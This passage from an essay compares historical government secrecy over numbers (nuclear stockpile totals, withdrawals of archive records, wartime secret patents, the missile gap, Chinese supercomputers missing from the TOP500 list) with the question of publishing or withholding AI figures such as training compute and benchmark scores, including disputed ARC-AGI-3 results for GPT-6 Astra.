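| September 2023 | 3,748 | 2024 |

The first Trump administration published the 2017 warhead total, but in April 2019 the Energy Department refused to declassify the 2018 figure, which the Federation of American Scientists had requested, and gave no reason. The Biden administration released that figure in October 2021, again citing nonproliferation and disarmament. It was 37 warheads, or about 1%, lower than the 2017 total. The Biden administration then declined requests for newer totals before publishing another set in July 2024.

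No law requires the government to publish its nuclear stockpile total each year. Stockpile numbers are Formerly Restricted Data, the category for information about the military use of nuclear weapons. Quist explains that the Energy and Defense departments must agree before either can publish such information, and that the president decides if they disagree. The totals up to September 2023 are public, and each later one stays secret until it is released through this process.

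These refusals all concerned new totals. The government did not try to withdraw the figure of 3,822 warheads it had already announced, and it repeated that figure in the 2021 release. A refusal is also more noticeable when earlier figures were published regularly. A developer that stopped publishing total training compute after doing so for every model would invite the same speculation about what had changed.

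### The search for nuclear secrets in open files

The Energy Department did try to take information back, in a much larger effort. Agencies declassified old records very quickly in the second half of the 1990s, and the department worried that other agencies' reviewers were releasing nuclear information they had no authority to release. Allegations of Chinese nuclear espionage added to the alarm. In 1998 Congress ordered safeguards against such releases through the Kyl-Lott amendments, and the department began searching the open shelves of the National Archives. The department regarded the nuclear information as secret all along because nobody with the proper authority had declassified it, so the department did not have to meet the legal conditions for reclassification.

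The Department of Energy (1999) told Congress that it had audited about 52 million pages by December of that year. The table gives the results of five other reports.

| Report | Pages examined | Pages with nuclear secrets | Found per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, State Department and other files | about 100 million | 840 | 8 |
| August 2001 | about 28 million | 60 | 2 |
| Undated, microfilm | 2,591,400 | 9 | 3 |
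| August 2006 | more than 465,000 | 736 | about 1,600 |
| May 2007 | 4,031,160 | 1,193 | 296 |

The first three rows come from the Department of Energy, the fourth from Aftergood's *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* (2006), and the last from the department's *Twenty-Fifth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data* (2007). The rates differ so widely that the choice of boxes must have mattered a great deal. In the 2007 search, 137 Army documents from 1965 contained 215 of the 339 pages of Restricted Data, a category that includes weapon designs. A search that began with the most likely files would have found most of these pages without going through millions of others.

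The department's first twenty-one reports covered more than 204 million pages, according to *How Many and Where Were the Nukes?* (Burr, 2006). Reviewers withdrew 6,640 of those pages, or about one in 31,000. The search cost nearly $22 million, or about $3,300 for each page withdrawn. Only 2,314 of the withdrawn pages contained Restricted Data, so the cost was about $9,500 for each of those. The other 4,326 contained Formerly Restricted Data, such as old stockpile numbers and storage sites.

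The 204 million pages probably include many that nobody read individually. In April 2006, government auditors described the same search as covering more than 35 million pages.

The Department of Energy had a serious argument for reviewing the records. It said that early weapon designs, such as those from the 1950s, are valuable to a country building its first bomb because they are technically simpler. Burr accepts the case for protecting designs but wonders whether any adversary would have found so few pages among so many, and nobody has shown whether one did.

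The case for withdrawing the other pages was weaker. In 2007 the department said it had withdrawn information about the use and deployment of weapons partly because adversaries could use it to assess the strength of the American arsenal. In 2010 the government published the size of that arsenal for every year since 1962. The withdrawn pages may have contained details that the 2010 release did not cover, such as the number of weapons at one base. But the documents dated from 1950 to 1966, and the forces they described had changed long before 2007.

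Prevention has since become the main approach. The U.S. Code's *Protection against inadvertent release of restricted data and formerly restricted data*, as it stood in July 2026, requires officials to plan for a page-by-page check of records before automatic declassification, unless the records are highly unlikely to contain nuclear secrets. This check happens before any reader has a copy.

### The National Archives withdrawals

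While the Energy Department reported its searches to Congress, other agencies were quietly removing records from public view. The researcher Matthew Aid wrote to the National Archives about the removals in December 2005 and later supplied fifteen examples of historical records that had disappeared. The Archives asked for an independent check.

The Information Security Oversight Office's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) found that ten separate reviews had withdrawn at least 25,315 records since 1999. The auditors examined a sample of 1,353 and judged that 64% clearly met the standards for secrecy, 24% clearly did not, and 12% were questionable. The results varied greatly between reviews.

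| Review | Records withdrawn | Sample | Properly secret | Questionable | Wrongly withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | at least 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| CIA, State Department intelligence files | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| Kennedy Library | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| CIA, after copies appeared online | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| Emergency management agency (FEMA) | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

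The overall figure of 24% can mislead because the auditors pooled samples that covered very different shares of each review. They looked at every FEMA record but only about one in forty-four of the Air Force's. Weighting each review by the number of records it withdrew lowers the share wrongly withdrawn to about 12% and raises the questionable share to about 17%. The auditors also counted every FEMA withdrawal as wrong, even if the contents were sensitive, because the agency had properly declassified the records in 1994 and the rules in 2002 did not allow anyone to reclassify them.

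The "properly secret" share may be too high, because the auditors put a record in this group if any of the information in it clearly met the standards. In the CIA review that followed the online copies, about 45% of the records in this group qualified only because they contained the name of a CIA official. Nearly all of these contained one of two names, one of which the CIA had already declassified elsewhere. Some were originally unclassified documents on which someone had handwritten the name in the margin.

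A finding that an agency may keep a record secret does not mean that it should. The Kennedy Library had the best result in the audit, but when other agencies reviewed the first 405 documents its staff had flagged, they decided that 319 could be fully public. The auditors criticised agencies for often asking whether they could classify a record but seldom whether doing so would serve any purpose. Some of the same information was available in the State Department's published histories, or in a CIA database that the public could search at the National Archives.

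Removing a few sensitive records from a public collection can draw attention to them, so the CIA once removed many harmless records as well. In 1999, lawyers at the National Archives noticed wrongly declassified records among State Department files that had been open since 1995. The State Department and then the CIA searched the 55 boxes again. The CIA marked a first group of records, and its reviewers proposed to keep less than 1% of them entirely secret, black out parts of another 68%, and release 32% in full. The agency withheld the whole group anyway, along with a similar number of unclassified records to hide which ones it cared about. The repeated searches also destroyed the original order of the papers in many boxes, which historians use to understand how an office worked.

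The other CIA review began in 2005, when the agency learned that a researcher had put a collection of declassified documents on the internet. It searched about 50,000 pages of the original files and withdrew 254 records. The CIA itself had apparently declassified 28 of these in response to information requests. Withdrawing the originals also did not remove the researcher's copies, which had prompted the search.

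The Air Force's decisions were more likely to be right when they served its original aim, which was to protect certain intelligence sources that earlier reviewers had failed to recognise. But only 4,449 of its 17,702 withdrawals were for this purpose. Most of the rest were records that reviewers set aside for more than twenty other agencies to check, and the error rate was higher there. Across the audit, agencies made more mistakes about other agencies' information than about their own. A Commerce Department official judging whether a hacking score endangered the electricity grid would presumably have the same difficulty.

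Secrecy about the reviews made the errors harder to catch. The National Archives had signed classified agreements with the CIA and the Air Force about how to remove the records. The slips that replaced withdrawn documents gave so little information that researchers could hardly tell whether a formal request was worth making. After the audit, the agencies agreed to announce how many records they withdrew, and the first *FY 2006 Report of Withdrawals* gave quarterly counts by agency. The Archivist promised never to sign such agreements again. A similar public count for AI figures would let outsiders see how often officials remove figures, but not which ones.

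### Missile numbers that everyone knew

A few months after the audit, Burr described a different kind of review, in which Pentagon officials blacked out missile numbers in newly released documents but left the same numbers in older public copies. During the 1960s and 1970s, secretaries of defence had regularly told Congress and the public how many missiles the country had. The totals peaked at 1,000 Minuteman and 54 Titan II missiles on land, and 656 missiles on submarines. The secretaries wanted the Soviet Union to know, because a force can deter an enemy only if the enemy believes it exists.

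On 9 March 1971, Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird gave a House committee a chart of these forces. A contractor copied Laird's figures into a history of air and missile defence in the mid-1970s and marked the charts unclassified. When Pentagon reviewers released the history about thirty years later, they blacked out the numbers. According to The Spokesman-Review (2006), the National Archives released a copy of Robert McNamara's 75-page 1964 memo to President Johnson in 1999 with many of the numbers visible, and the Pentagon released another copy in 2006 with the same numbers hidden.

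The reviewers relied on a rule that allows officials to classify information about military plans, weapons systems or operations. Burr thinks they probably did not know where the contractor's charts had come from, though he doubts knowing would have made a difference. They seem to have asked only whether the numbers belonged to a sensitive category, which a reviewer can decide without checking whether the numbers are already public.

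In a March 1967 memo, Raymond Garthoff, a State Department expert, compared American and Soviet forces. The reviewers left more of his figures for Soviet missiles visible, though these came from secret intelligence, than of his figures for American missiles, which had never been secret. Burr filled in the missing American figures from the defence secretaries' published reports. He counted 934 Minuteman and 54 Titan II missiles on land and 592 missiles on submarines, for a total of 1,580. He warned that his numbers might be slightly off, much as someone estimating training compute would.

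On 26 September 2006, about five weeks after Burr published his account, the Pentagon reversed itself and released Laird's charts in full. It did so in response to an administrative appeal, though newspaper coverage in August may also have helped. Appeals about other documents were still pending.

Burr had more trouble with a 1968 list of arrangements for stationing nuclear weapons abroad or moving them through other countries. The Pentagon had removed the countries' names and most of the text from the list's 23 sections. He thought the sections were probably in alphabetical order, and that the longest ones would fit allies with complicated arrangements, such as Canada and Britain. One section mentioned a consent agreement of 13 January 1962, the date of an agreement with Italy that was already public. But he could not identify several of the countries and asked readers for suggestions.

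The list shows that thorough redaction can protect some details, even from an expert, but that the layout can easily reveal others. If a congressional committee blacked out the buyers' names in the chip-licence records but left the quantities visible and the entries in alphabetical order by buyer, anyone familiar with the industry could probably identify the largest buyers.

Officials also had better reasons for secrecy about the overseas deployments than about the missile totals. Some host governments, including Japan's, did not want their citizens to learn what those governments had accepted. But the Pentagon still withheld the American side of the arrangements with Canada after Canada had declassified documents about its own side.

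### RAND's tests for public maps

After the attacks of September 2001, federal agencies removed many maps, overhead images and other geographic data from public view. They had little time and little guidance from above, and they later struggled to decide what should stay hidden. *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, a study by RAND, a research organisation that often works for the government, describes a more orderly way to decide. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces maps and images for the military, paid for the study together with the United States Geological Survey. The Geological Survey publishes a great deal of this kind of data, so it had an interest in keeping it open.

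For RAND's *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004), researchers imagined a series of attacks on infrastructure, military bases and cultural sites to find out what an attacker would need. They based these attacks on the methods that real groups had preferred. They then surveyed the geographic data that federal agencies offered to the public. They also examined more than 2,000 web pages and found over 300 other sources of similar information, including companies, universities, local governments and foreign organisations.

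A reviewer who follows RAND applies three tests in order. The first is whether the information would help someone choose a target or plan an attack. The second is whether the government is the only source, because removing one copy does little for security if others are easy to find. The third is whether the expected gain in security outweighs what the public would lose.

About 6% of the federal databases in RAND's sample contained information potentially useful to attackers, and fewer than 1% contained such information that was unavailable elsewhere. In a typical case, a federal agency's website showed the position of the Houchin oil platform, off the coast near Santa Barbara, California, but so did a commercial nautical chart and a county map. Attackers could also choose among many targets and many ways to learn about them, and even medium-quality images were good enough for most purposes.

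The low percentages support leaving most such data alone, with some reservations. One per cent of a large collection could still include something that matters. Some of the other sources had copied their data from the federal ones, so they might go out of date if the government stopped publishing. RAND's study also left out sensitive information that somebody might create by combining data from different sources, so it cannot settle the compilation argument.

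### The same tests for AI figures

RAND designed its tests for physical attacks, so they directly fit only one of the three AI figures below, the location of a data centre. For the other two, the relevant adversary is a criminal choosing a model or a competitor planning a training run. The judgments in the table are illustrative and do not come from RAND.

| | Helps an adversary? | Available elsewhere? | Public benefit |
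|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking benchmark score | Somewhat: it suggests which model to try | Usually, if the model is on sale | High: defenders learn how urgent their repairs are |
| Training-compute total | Somewhat: it suggests what a similar model would cost | Depends on what else the developer has published | High where a law uses a compute threshold |
| Data-centre location | Yes, for choosing a target | Usually, in permits, news reports and satellite images | Moderate: residents and electricity planners need it |

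A criminal who reads that a model solved 71% of a set of hacking tasks doesn't learn how to solve any of them, though the score may help him choose between models. Whether to remove a score is harder to decide for a restricted model than for one on sale, because the developer may be the only organisation able to produce it. Even then, the benefit to defenders counts against removal, because a bank that knows what the restricted model can do has some warning of what criminals may be able to do once similar models are on sale.

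Whether a training total passes the tests depends on the model. The total for Llama 3.1 405B fails the second test completely because Meta published several sets of figures that lead to the same answer. A closed model's total might pass the first two tests, in which case the decision would rest on the third. If the total is close to 10^25 or 10^26 operations, it helps regulators in Europe or California decide whether the developer has extra duties, and the public has a strong reason to know it. A total far above both thresholds matters less for this purpose because nobody doubts that the model exceeds them, but researchers who want to separate the effect of more computing from that of better algorithms would still need it.

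The location of a large data centre, like that of the Houchin platform, would help a saboteur, but he can also get it from a satellite image or a local newspaper, and the neighbours already know it. Details of the electrical equipment inside, however, may appear in only one planning document and interest few members of the public, so they could belong to the small share of information worth removing.

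The second test becomes harder to pass after publication, because every newspaper or archive that copies a figure becomes another source. A year later, the figure will usually have dozens. RAND's tests also leave out the attention that a removal attracts. The Information Security Oversight Office found that agencies ignored this problem even when the National Archives warned them about it. RAND also excluded combined data, so a reviewer would need a further step for figures that are mainly useful together, such as a data centre's power supply and the dates of a training run there.

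## Effects of secrecy on research and policy

RAND's third test asks reviewers to compare the gain in security with what the public would lose, but they seldom have any measure of that loss. Economists have one for inventions, because the American government has ordered thousands of patent applicants to keep their work secret and later lifted the orders. Researchers can compare those inventions with ones that stayed open. The evidence about policy is less exact, and comes mostly from cases in which governments had to act on poor figures about a rival.

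### Secret patents in the Second World War

An inventor normally receives a patent, which is a temporary monopoly, in return for describing the invention publicly. In July 1940 Congress let the Patent Office order secrecy for inventions whose disclosure might harm public safety or defence. An applicant under a secrecy order got no patent, could not appeal, and risked up to two years in prison for telling anyone about the invention.

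In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Daniel Gross (2022) describes how officials decided which patent applications to keep secret. Staff from four agencies read the applications that patent examiners sent them. The patent office issued a secrecy order if any one agency asked for it, but lifted an order only if all four agreed. Such a rule would lead to too much secrecy, according to Bostrom and colleagues' argument about lone decision-makers. Gross found evidence that officials issued orders carefully, but also that they preferred to leave existing orders in place as a precaution.

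The office issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 patent applications, on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It cancelled nearly all of them on 30 November 1945. Gross traced 8,475 of the applications in government archives, and 6,353 of these had become patents by 1979. His comparison group was 13,131 patents that officials had formally considered for secrecy but left open.

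To find out whether the orders worked, Gross took 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war and tracked them in later patents and in books Google has scanned. Until 1945, writers used the new words from secret patents no more than other new words, but then their use jumped. In books, the use of new words from patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open didn't jump. The orders therefore seem to have kept the ideas out of public view, though counting printed words can't show what spies had learned.

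The harm to later invention is harder to measure, because officials chose important inventions to keep secret. Secret patents eventually drew about 2.6 more citations than similar patents, against an average of 4.6, so a simple comparison would make secrecy look beneficial. Gross instead used differences in how long secrecy lasted. Most orders ended together, so an application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. He compared secret patents with open ones from the same technical class and filing year, then checked how the difference changed between early and late filings.

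Among applicants without contracts from the government's wartime research office, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. Gross found no such effect for contractors, who could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. The missing citations were mostly from patents filed three or four years after the secret one. Citations from later patents differed little, so he thinks the country lost a generation of follow-on work but did not permanently lose the inventions.

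Companies with the largest share of secret applications in a field were also more likely to stop patenting there, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small firms and those without government contracts. Gross found almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont, compared with about 10% of those from patents never considered for secrecy. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. His data can't rule out that some companies kept inventing but relied on trade secrets instead of patents. The citation record also begins only in 1947, so he couldn't observe citations during the war.

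### Secrecy orders in peacetime

Congress made the power to issue secrecy orders permanent in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, with yearly renewals of the orders and a right of appeal. De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, identified 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that the government had kept secret for a time. They wanted to compare secrecy with ordinary disclosure while the orders were still in force, whereas Gross compared long secrecy with short.

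Nobody can cite a secret patent application, so De Rassenfosse and colleagues studied the older, public patents that each secret application had cited. They matched these with other patents of the same class, filing year, type of owner (American or foreign) and number of citations before the secrecy order. If publishing the secret invention would have encouraged more work along the same line, the older patents should have received fewer citations than their matches after the order took effect.

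When secrecy orders lasted at least three years, the older patents received on average 1.35 fewer citations than the comparison group during the secret period. The headline reduction of 41% is this shortfall as a share of the whole sample's average of 3.31 citations. As a share of the comparison group's average of 3.72, it is 36%, and a statistical model better suited to counts gave 29%. The gap didn't close in the five years after the orders ended.

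Two further checks make the result more convincing. Orders lasting less than a year had no detectable effect, as expected, because the office didn't publish patents until it granted them, which usually took longer than a year anyway. The drop in citations was also proportionally larger among companies outside defence contracting than among defence contractors. If the whole effect came from defence firms hiding their own follow-on work, the drop should have been larger among the contractors. Still, the study compared matched patents rather than running an experiment, so military technologies may have differed in ways that the matching missed.

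The American Inventors Protection Act required the US Patent Office to publish many applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted the patent. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed the idea, arguing that it would discourage inventors. But patenting and research spending rose, according to an analysis on the website of CEPR, a network of economists.

### Why a number differs from an invention

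Applying the 41% to AI figures would be a mistake. Engineers can build on a patent because it explains how to make something, but a training compute total or a benchmark score contains no method. People use these figures to choose between models, apply a law or fit a trend, and patent citations don't record any of these uses.

Some of the harm from secrecy orders came from losing the patent. A company that couldn't sell its invention or stop others from copying it had good reason to leave the field, but an AI developer can still sell a model after the model's hacking score is removed from a website.

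In both studies the government acted before publication, so they measure the harm done by withholding information. Withdrawing published figures would probably harm researchers less and protect less, because copies would already be in circulation. But losing a figure could be worse than losing a chemical process, because other researchers can't rediscover a training total as they might the process. A figure is also more useful as part of a series, where one missing value can spoil a comparison between the values on either side.

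The patent studies support the modest conclusion that secrecy can work and still slow other people's research for years, and that officials who see only the protected secret will tend to overlook the slowdown. Neither study shows how much keeping a compute total secret would slow research.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. American intelligence agencies then had to estimate how many such missiles the Soviet Union would have, with very little information from inside the country.

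| Source | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| Estimate of December 1957 | Up to 10 by mid-1959 |
| Estimate of August 1958 | Possibly 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| Estimate of September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place |
| Later evidence, for 1961 | About 4 |

The 1958 estimate described how many missiles Soviet industry could build, which analysts could roughly judge, rather than how many the Soviet leaders had decided to build. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the higher numbers by boasting in November 1959 that a single factory had produced 250 missiles in a year.

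American secrecy made the error harder to correct. U-2 spy planes had been flying over the Soviet Union since 1956, and their photographs showed little sign of a large missile force. The flights didn't cover the whole country, so the photographs couldn't prove that the missiles weren't there, and President Eisenhower couldn't publish them without revealing the flights. Senator John F. Kennedy and others accused the administration of letting the country fall behind, and Kennedy used the charge in his 1960 presidential campaign. Satellite photographs settled the question in 1961. That October a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States had the stronger force.

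By then Eisenhower had expanded the missile programmes under pressure from Congress, and Kennedy had asked in March 1961 for more missile submarines and twice the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States wouldn't have needed to build so large an arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans.

McNamara's remark is a participant's judgment, not a measurement. The armed services competed for money, and members of Congress wanted contracts for their districts, so spending would probably have risen somewhat even with perfect information. But it is clear enough that bad estimates circulated in public while better evidence stayed secret, and that politicians used the bad estimates.

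A government that classified its tests of foreign AI models could end up in the same position. Its officials might know that a rival's model was mediocre but be unable to say so while Congress debated an emergency budget.

### Secrecy that holds a rival back

The best historical argument for secrecy also concerns a number. Before and during the Second World War, physicists reportedly led by Leo Szilard kept results out of journals because they feared a German atomic bomb, as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) recounts. One of these results was a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which showed that sufficiently pure graphite could be used in a reactor. The German physicists' own measurement was too high, probably because their graphite was impure, so they turned to heavy water, which was scarce.

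If the American figure for graphite had appeared in a journal, the Germans might have checked their own again. The German project also lacked money and political priority, so a better number might not have led to a bomb. Still, the physicists who withheld the figure had good reason to, because a rival could have used it to settle a specific question it was then working on. A training compute total is seldom useful in that way, except to a rival considering a similar run. The example gives weaker support for withdrawing a published figure, since Szilard's colleagues withheld theirs before anyone in Germany had read it.

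Secrecy can also help by keeping a rival uncertain. For a few years Khrushchev got some of the diplomatic benefit of a large missile force with only a handful of missiles. This backfired when the United States built a large force of its own. A government that hides its AI figures can't control whether its rival guesses too low, and may relax, or guesses too high, and may spend more and take greater risks to catch up.

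### Chinese machines and the TOP500 list

The TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers published every June and November since 1993, is the closest case to a public series of AI compute figures. To enter, an operator runs a standard calculation called Linpack and submits the result. The score measures the computer's speed, not the total number of operations it performs. One petaflop is 10^15 operations a second, and one exaflop ("exascale" performance) is 10^18.

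Chinese machines led the list for much of the 2010s. Sunway TaihuLight, at the national centre in Wuxi, came first in 2016 and 2017 with 93 petaflops. The leading Chinese centres then stopped submitting new machines, but accounts disagree about when. InsideHPC (2025) dates the halt to 2017, while Jon Peddie Research (2026) dates the last Linpack submission to 2019. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* dates the end of submissions from the fastest systems to about 2021, and Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) dates the halt to 2023.

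A date of about 2021 best fits the leading machines. According to Data Center Dynamics, China secretly set up the world's first exascale computer, OceanLight, that year, and OceanLight has never appeared on the list. The 2017 date may come from confusing the last Chinese first place with the last Chinese entry. China still had 173 systems in the ranking in 2022, more than any other country, and some of its universities were still sending data. Reuters's later date may refer to the end of these smaller submissions.

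Sanctions are the most likely reason that Chinese submissions to the TOP500 list of supercomputers stopped. By 2022 the United States had put at least twelve Chinese organisations connected with supercomputing on an export blacklist, including the Wuxi centre. A Chinese scientist told the South China Morning Post (*China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*) that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of trade frictions. *Global Times*, a Communist Party tabloid, also warned that companies which did well on the list might face harsher sanctions. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, has said that Chinese researchers told him they weren't allowed to submit. Nobody has produced a written order, so this explanation rests on testimony. The United States kept tightening its controls anyway, and it is impossible to know whether it would have gone further with better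 figures.

Outsiders still learned something about the machines, because Chinese scientists described work on OceanLight and another system, Tianhe-3, in papers for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for scientific computing. Outside estimates put their sustained speeds at about 1.05 and 1.3 exaflops. But in the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500*, Dongarra called their performance "a mystery" because nobody had submitted benchmark runs.

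China's own ranking didn't supply the missing figures. According to Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024*, the hundred machines on it had a combined speed of 1.406 exaflops, up from 1.398 the year before. If outside estimates are right, OceanLight and Tianhe-3 alone total about 2.35 exaflops. If so, a reader who trusted the official total would have missed more computing power than it included, and might also have concluded that Chinese supercomputing had stopped growing.

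In June 2026 a Chinese supercomputer again ranked first on the TOP500 list. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives LineShine, at the national centre in Shenzhen, a measured speed of 2.198 exaflops, against 1.809 for the leading American machine, El Capitan. Jon Peddie Research points out that LineShine's speed of two exaflops had previously been only a claim. LineShine uses chips designed in China, so publicity exposed fewer foreign suppliers that Washington could cut off. Its builders reportedly used no public money, which may also have made disclosure less risky.

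The series therefore remains incomplete despite the return. The centre published a flattering result for a machine that was hard to sanction, while OceanLight and Tianhe-3 stayed off the list. In the latest edition, released on 16 November (TOP500, 2026), LineShine was still first, the top ten was unchanged, and no other large Chinese system had appeared.

The country totals have become especially misleading. China's count fell from 173 in 2022 to 30 by June 2026, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026), and to 18 by November, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). The list always has 500 places, so the 27 new systems in November replaced 27 others, at least 12 of them Chinese. Older machines drop off the list as faster ones are added, even if they are still running. If China doesn't report replacements,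 its total falls even if its real capacity grows.

The refusal applied only to new figures. TaihuLight's 93 petaflops stayed in the record, so researchers can still study Chinese supercomputing up to the late 2010s, but they can't use the list to say which country has had more computing power since then. In 2023 Dongarra thought the United States was probably behind China at exascale, and a complete list would have let others check that judgment. Secrecy may have done harm in China as well. Zhou Yu, a geographer who studies Chinese technology, warned in 2022 that it would reduce competitive pressure on the country's supercomputer companies.

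Even a complete list would be of little use for assessing AI, because Linpack uses highly precise 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses shorter ones. On a separate mixed-precision test, LineShine came fourth, at 7.92 exaflops. That equals the peak 16-bit speed of about 8,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, or the speed of roughly 20,000 at 40% utilisation, which is a tenth of Colossus 1's capacity in February 2025. This is still substantial, since at that speed LineShine would reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations in about 15 days, though real training would run more slowly.

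The companies that own most AI chips generally don't submit their machines to TOP500 either. The list's organisers, quoted in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), cite an estimate that five large American cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chinese secrecy and American companies' lack of commercial interest have both left the list less complete, so researchers now have to rely on outside estimates, which are rougher than standard test results.

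### What AI policy would lose

AI forecasts similarly depend on a few public data series. In the timelines forecast behind its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project extrapolated METR's published time horizons to the level at which it thought a model could take over programming work. There was no equally long public record of the same kind to use instead. Nobody has measured what governments lose when such a series stops, but arithmetic can show how a forecast would change.

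Suppose the leading model's time horizon is now ten hours at a 50% success rate. It has doubled every four months over the past year, after doubling every seven months before that. A forecaster wants to know when it will reach a working month, or about 167 hours. If *d* is the doubling time,

Time to target = *d* × log₂(target ÷ latest horizon)

The target is 16.7 times the latest horizon, which takes about 4.1 doublings, so at the recent pace the answer is 16 months.

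Now suppose the evaluators stopped publishing a year ago. The last public horizon is 1.25 hours, and the forecaster knows only the older, slower trend. At that rate, reaching the target from 1.25 hours takes about 7.1 doublings, or 49 months, and 12 of those months have passed. The forecaster therefore puts the target 37 months away, nearly two years later than the forecast based on complete data. The later forecast could still prove more accurate if progress slowed, but the forecaster would have missed the acceleration.

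Removing one old value from the middle of a data series would hardly change the estimated trend. The newest values affect the trend most, and a cautious official is most likely to withhold those. If they were withheld, developers would still have their internal tests, but legislators would have to ask the companies they regulate how quickly the technology was improving.

Estimates of the distance between American and Chinese models are even more sensitive. Analysts usually measure the gap as the time between the Chinese model with the best score and the first American model that reached that score. In January 2026, Epoch AI used its capability index to estimate that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. CAISI also published its own comparisons before it halted its reports, as a later section describes.

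Missing scores bias estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones, in a direction that depends on which country's score is missing. Suppose the first American model to reach 150 on an index came out in March and the first Chinese model to do so came out in October, a gap of seven months. If a review removes the March score and the next American model at that level came out in June, the gap appears to be four months. If the Chinese score is missing instead, the gap seems to grow by a month every month until another Chinese result at that level appears. Supporters and opponents of chip export controls both cite this gap, so the error could affect policy even if every remaining score were accurate.

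An American review would probably cause the first of these errors. Chinese developers release many of their best models for download, so outsiders can keep testing them, while the leading American models are mostly closed. If the American models' scores disappeared, the public would still know roughly how good Chinese models were but would know less about how far ahead the American ones were.

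## How accurate developers' own AI figures are

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models can be wrong even when no score is missing, because the scores may be inaccurate or measure different things. Reviewers therefore have to check both whether a test produced the published number and whether readers can tell what it measures. In most of the 2026 cases below, a test did produce the number, but people misinterpreted it.

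### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. OpenAI launched its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. The opening of its announcement claimed a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 without naming a harness. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published the same day by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports a score of 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% on another, the Provider Adapter.

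The two harnesses differ in what information they keep for the model. The Standard harness keeps only the notes Astra writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and when the record of a game grows too long, it condenses the record instead of cutting off the beginning.

The two headline scores also come from different effort settings, which control how much reasoning a model does before it acts.

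| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

At equal effort, changing the harness changes the score by between 36 and 81 points. Effort affects scores a great deal on the Standard harness but hardly at all on the other. Astra also did worse on the Standard harness with low effort than with none, an odd result that makes any single row seem less reliable.

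ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for the other approach five weeks earlier. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on the two settings it uses in its own products, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games while producing a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in that result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed a larger effect.

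Both arguments are reasonable. A customer wants to know what the product can do with its normal settings, while someone comparing companies needs each company's model tested under the same conditions. ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels them, but readers still mix them up. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread widely, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that it published the comparison too. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still far above Sol's 7.8%.

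Comparing Sol's 38.3% with Astra's 99.9% wouldn't be fair either, because Sol's score comes from the public games and Astra's comes from a set that the foundation mostly keeps private. TNW also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. So the 99.9% score alone doesn't show that Astra is the more capable of the two models.

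The scoring rule can also mislead. ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48%. Both can be true, because a player who wins still gets a lower score for using more actions than the human baseline. A reader who takes 100% as the human level will think a model that scores 62.7% is worse than an ordinary person, while one who has read OpenAI's estimate may think it is better.

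### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

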